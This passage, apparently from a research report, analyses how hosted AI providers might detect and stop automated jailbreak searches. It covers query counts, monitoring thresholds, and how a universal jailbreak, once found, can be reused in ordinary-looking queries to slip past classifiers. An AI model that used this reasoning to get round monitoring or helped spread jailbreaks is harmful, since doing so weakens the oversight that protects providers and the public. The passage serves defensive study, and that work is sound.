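Unlike rented computing, a hosted model is under the defender's control, so the defender can refuse an attacker's queries. A company that could reliably link those queries might stop a search after a few dozen, however much money the attacker had, though even that might sometimes be too late. When the search attack by Nasr and colleagues succeeded, the median number of queries it needed ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and defence. Monitoring that waits for hundreds of suspicious queries would miss most of those attacks, but it could still catch an attack that needs 660,000.

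The defender also has to catch the search before it finishes. A universal jailbreak works on new questions, so the attacker only has to run the search once and can then reuse or share the result in ordinary-looking single queries. The cost per harmful reply can therefore become very small even if the search was expensive. The defender can retrain its classifier after discovering the prompt, but may not discover it quickly.

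It is still uncertain how long a real attacker could keep searching, because Davies and colleagues used accounts that the companies had agreed not to ban, and Sabolić and colleagues attacked a monitor they had built themselves. A more realistic test would use ordinary accounts on a live service with bans and monitoring active, and would count the accounts and queries the attacker used before succeeding or giving up.
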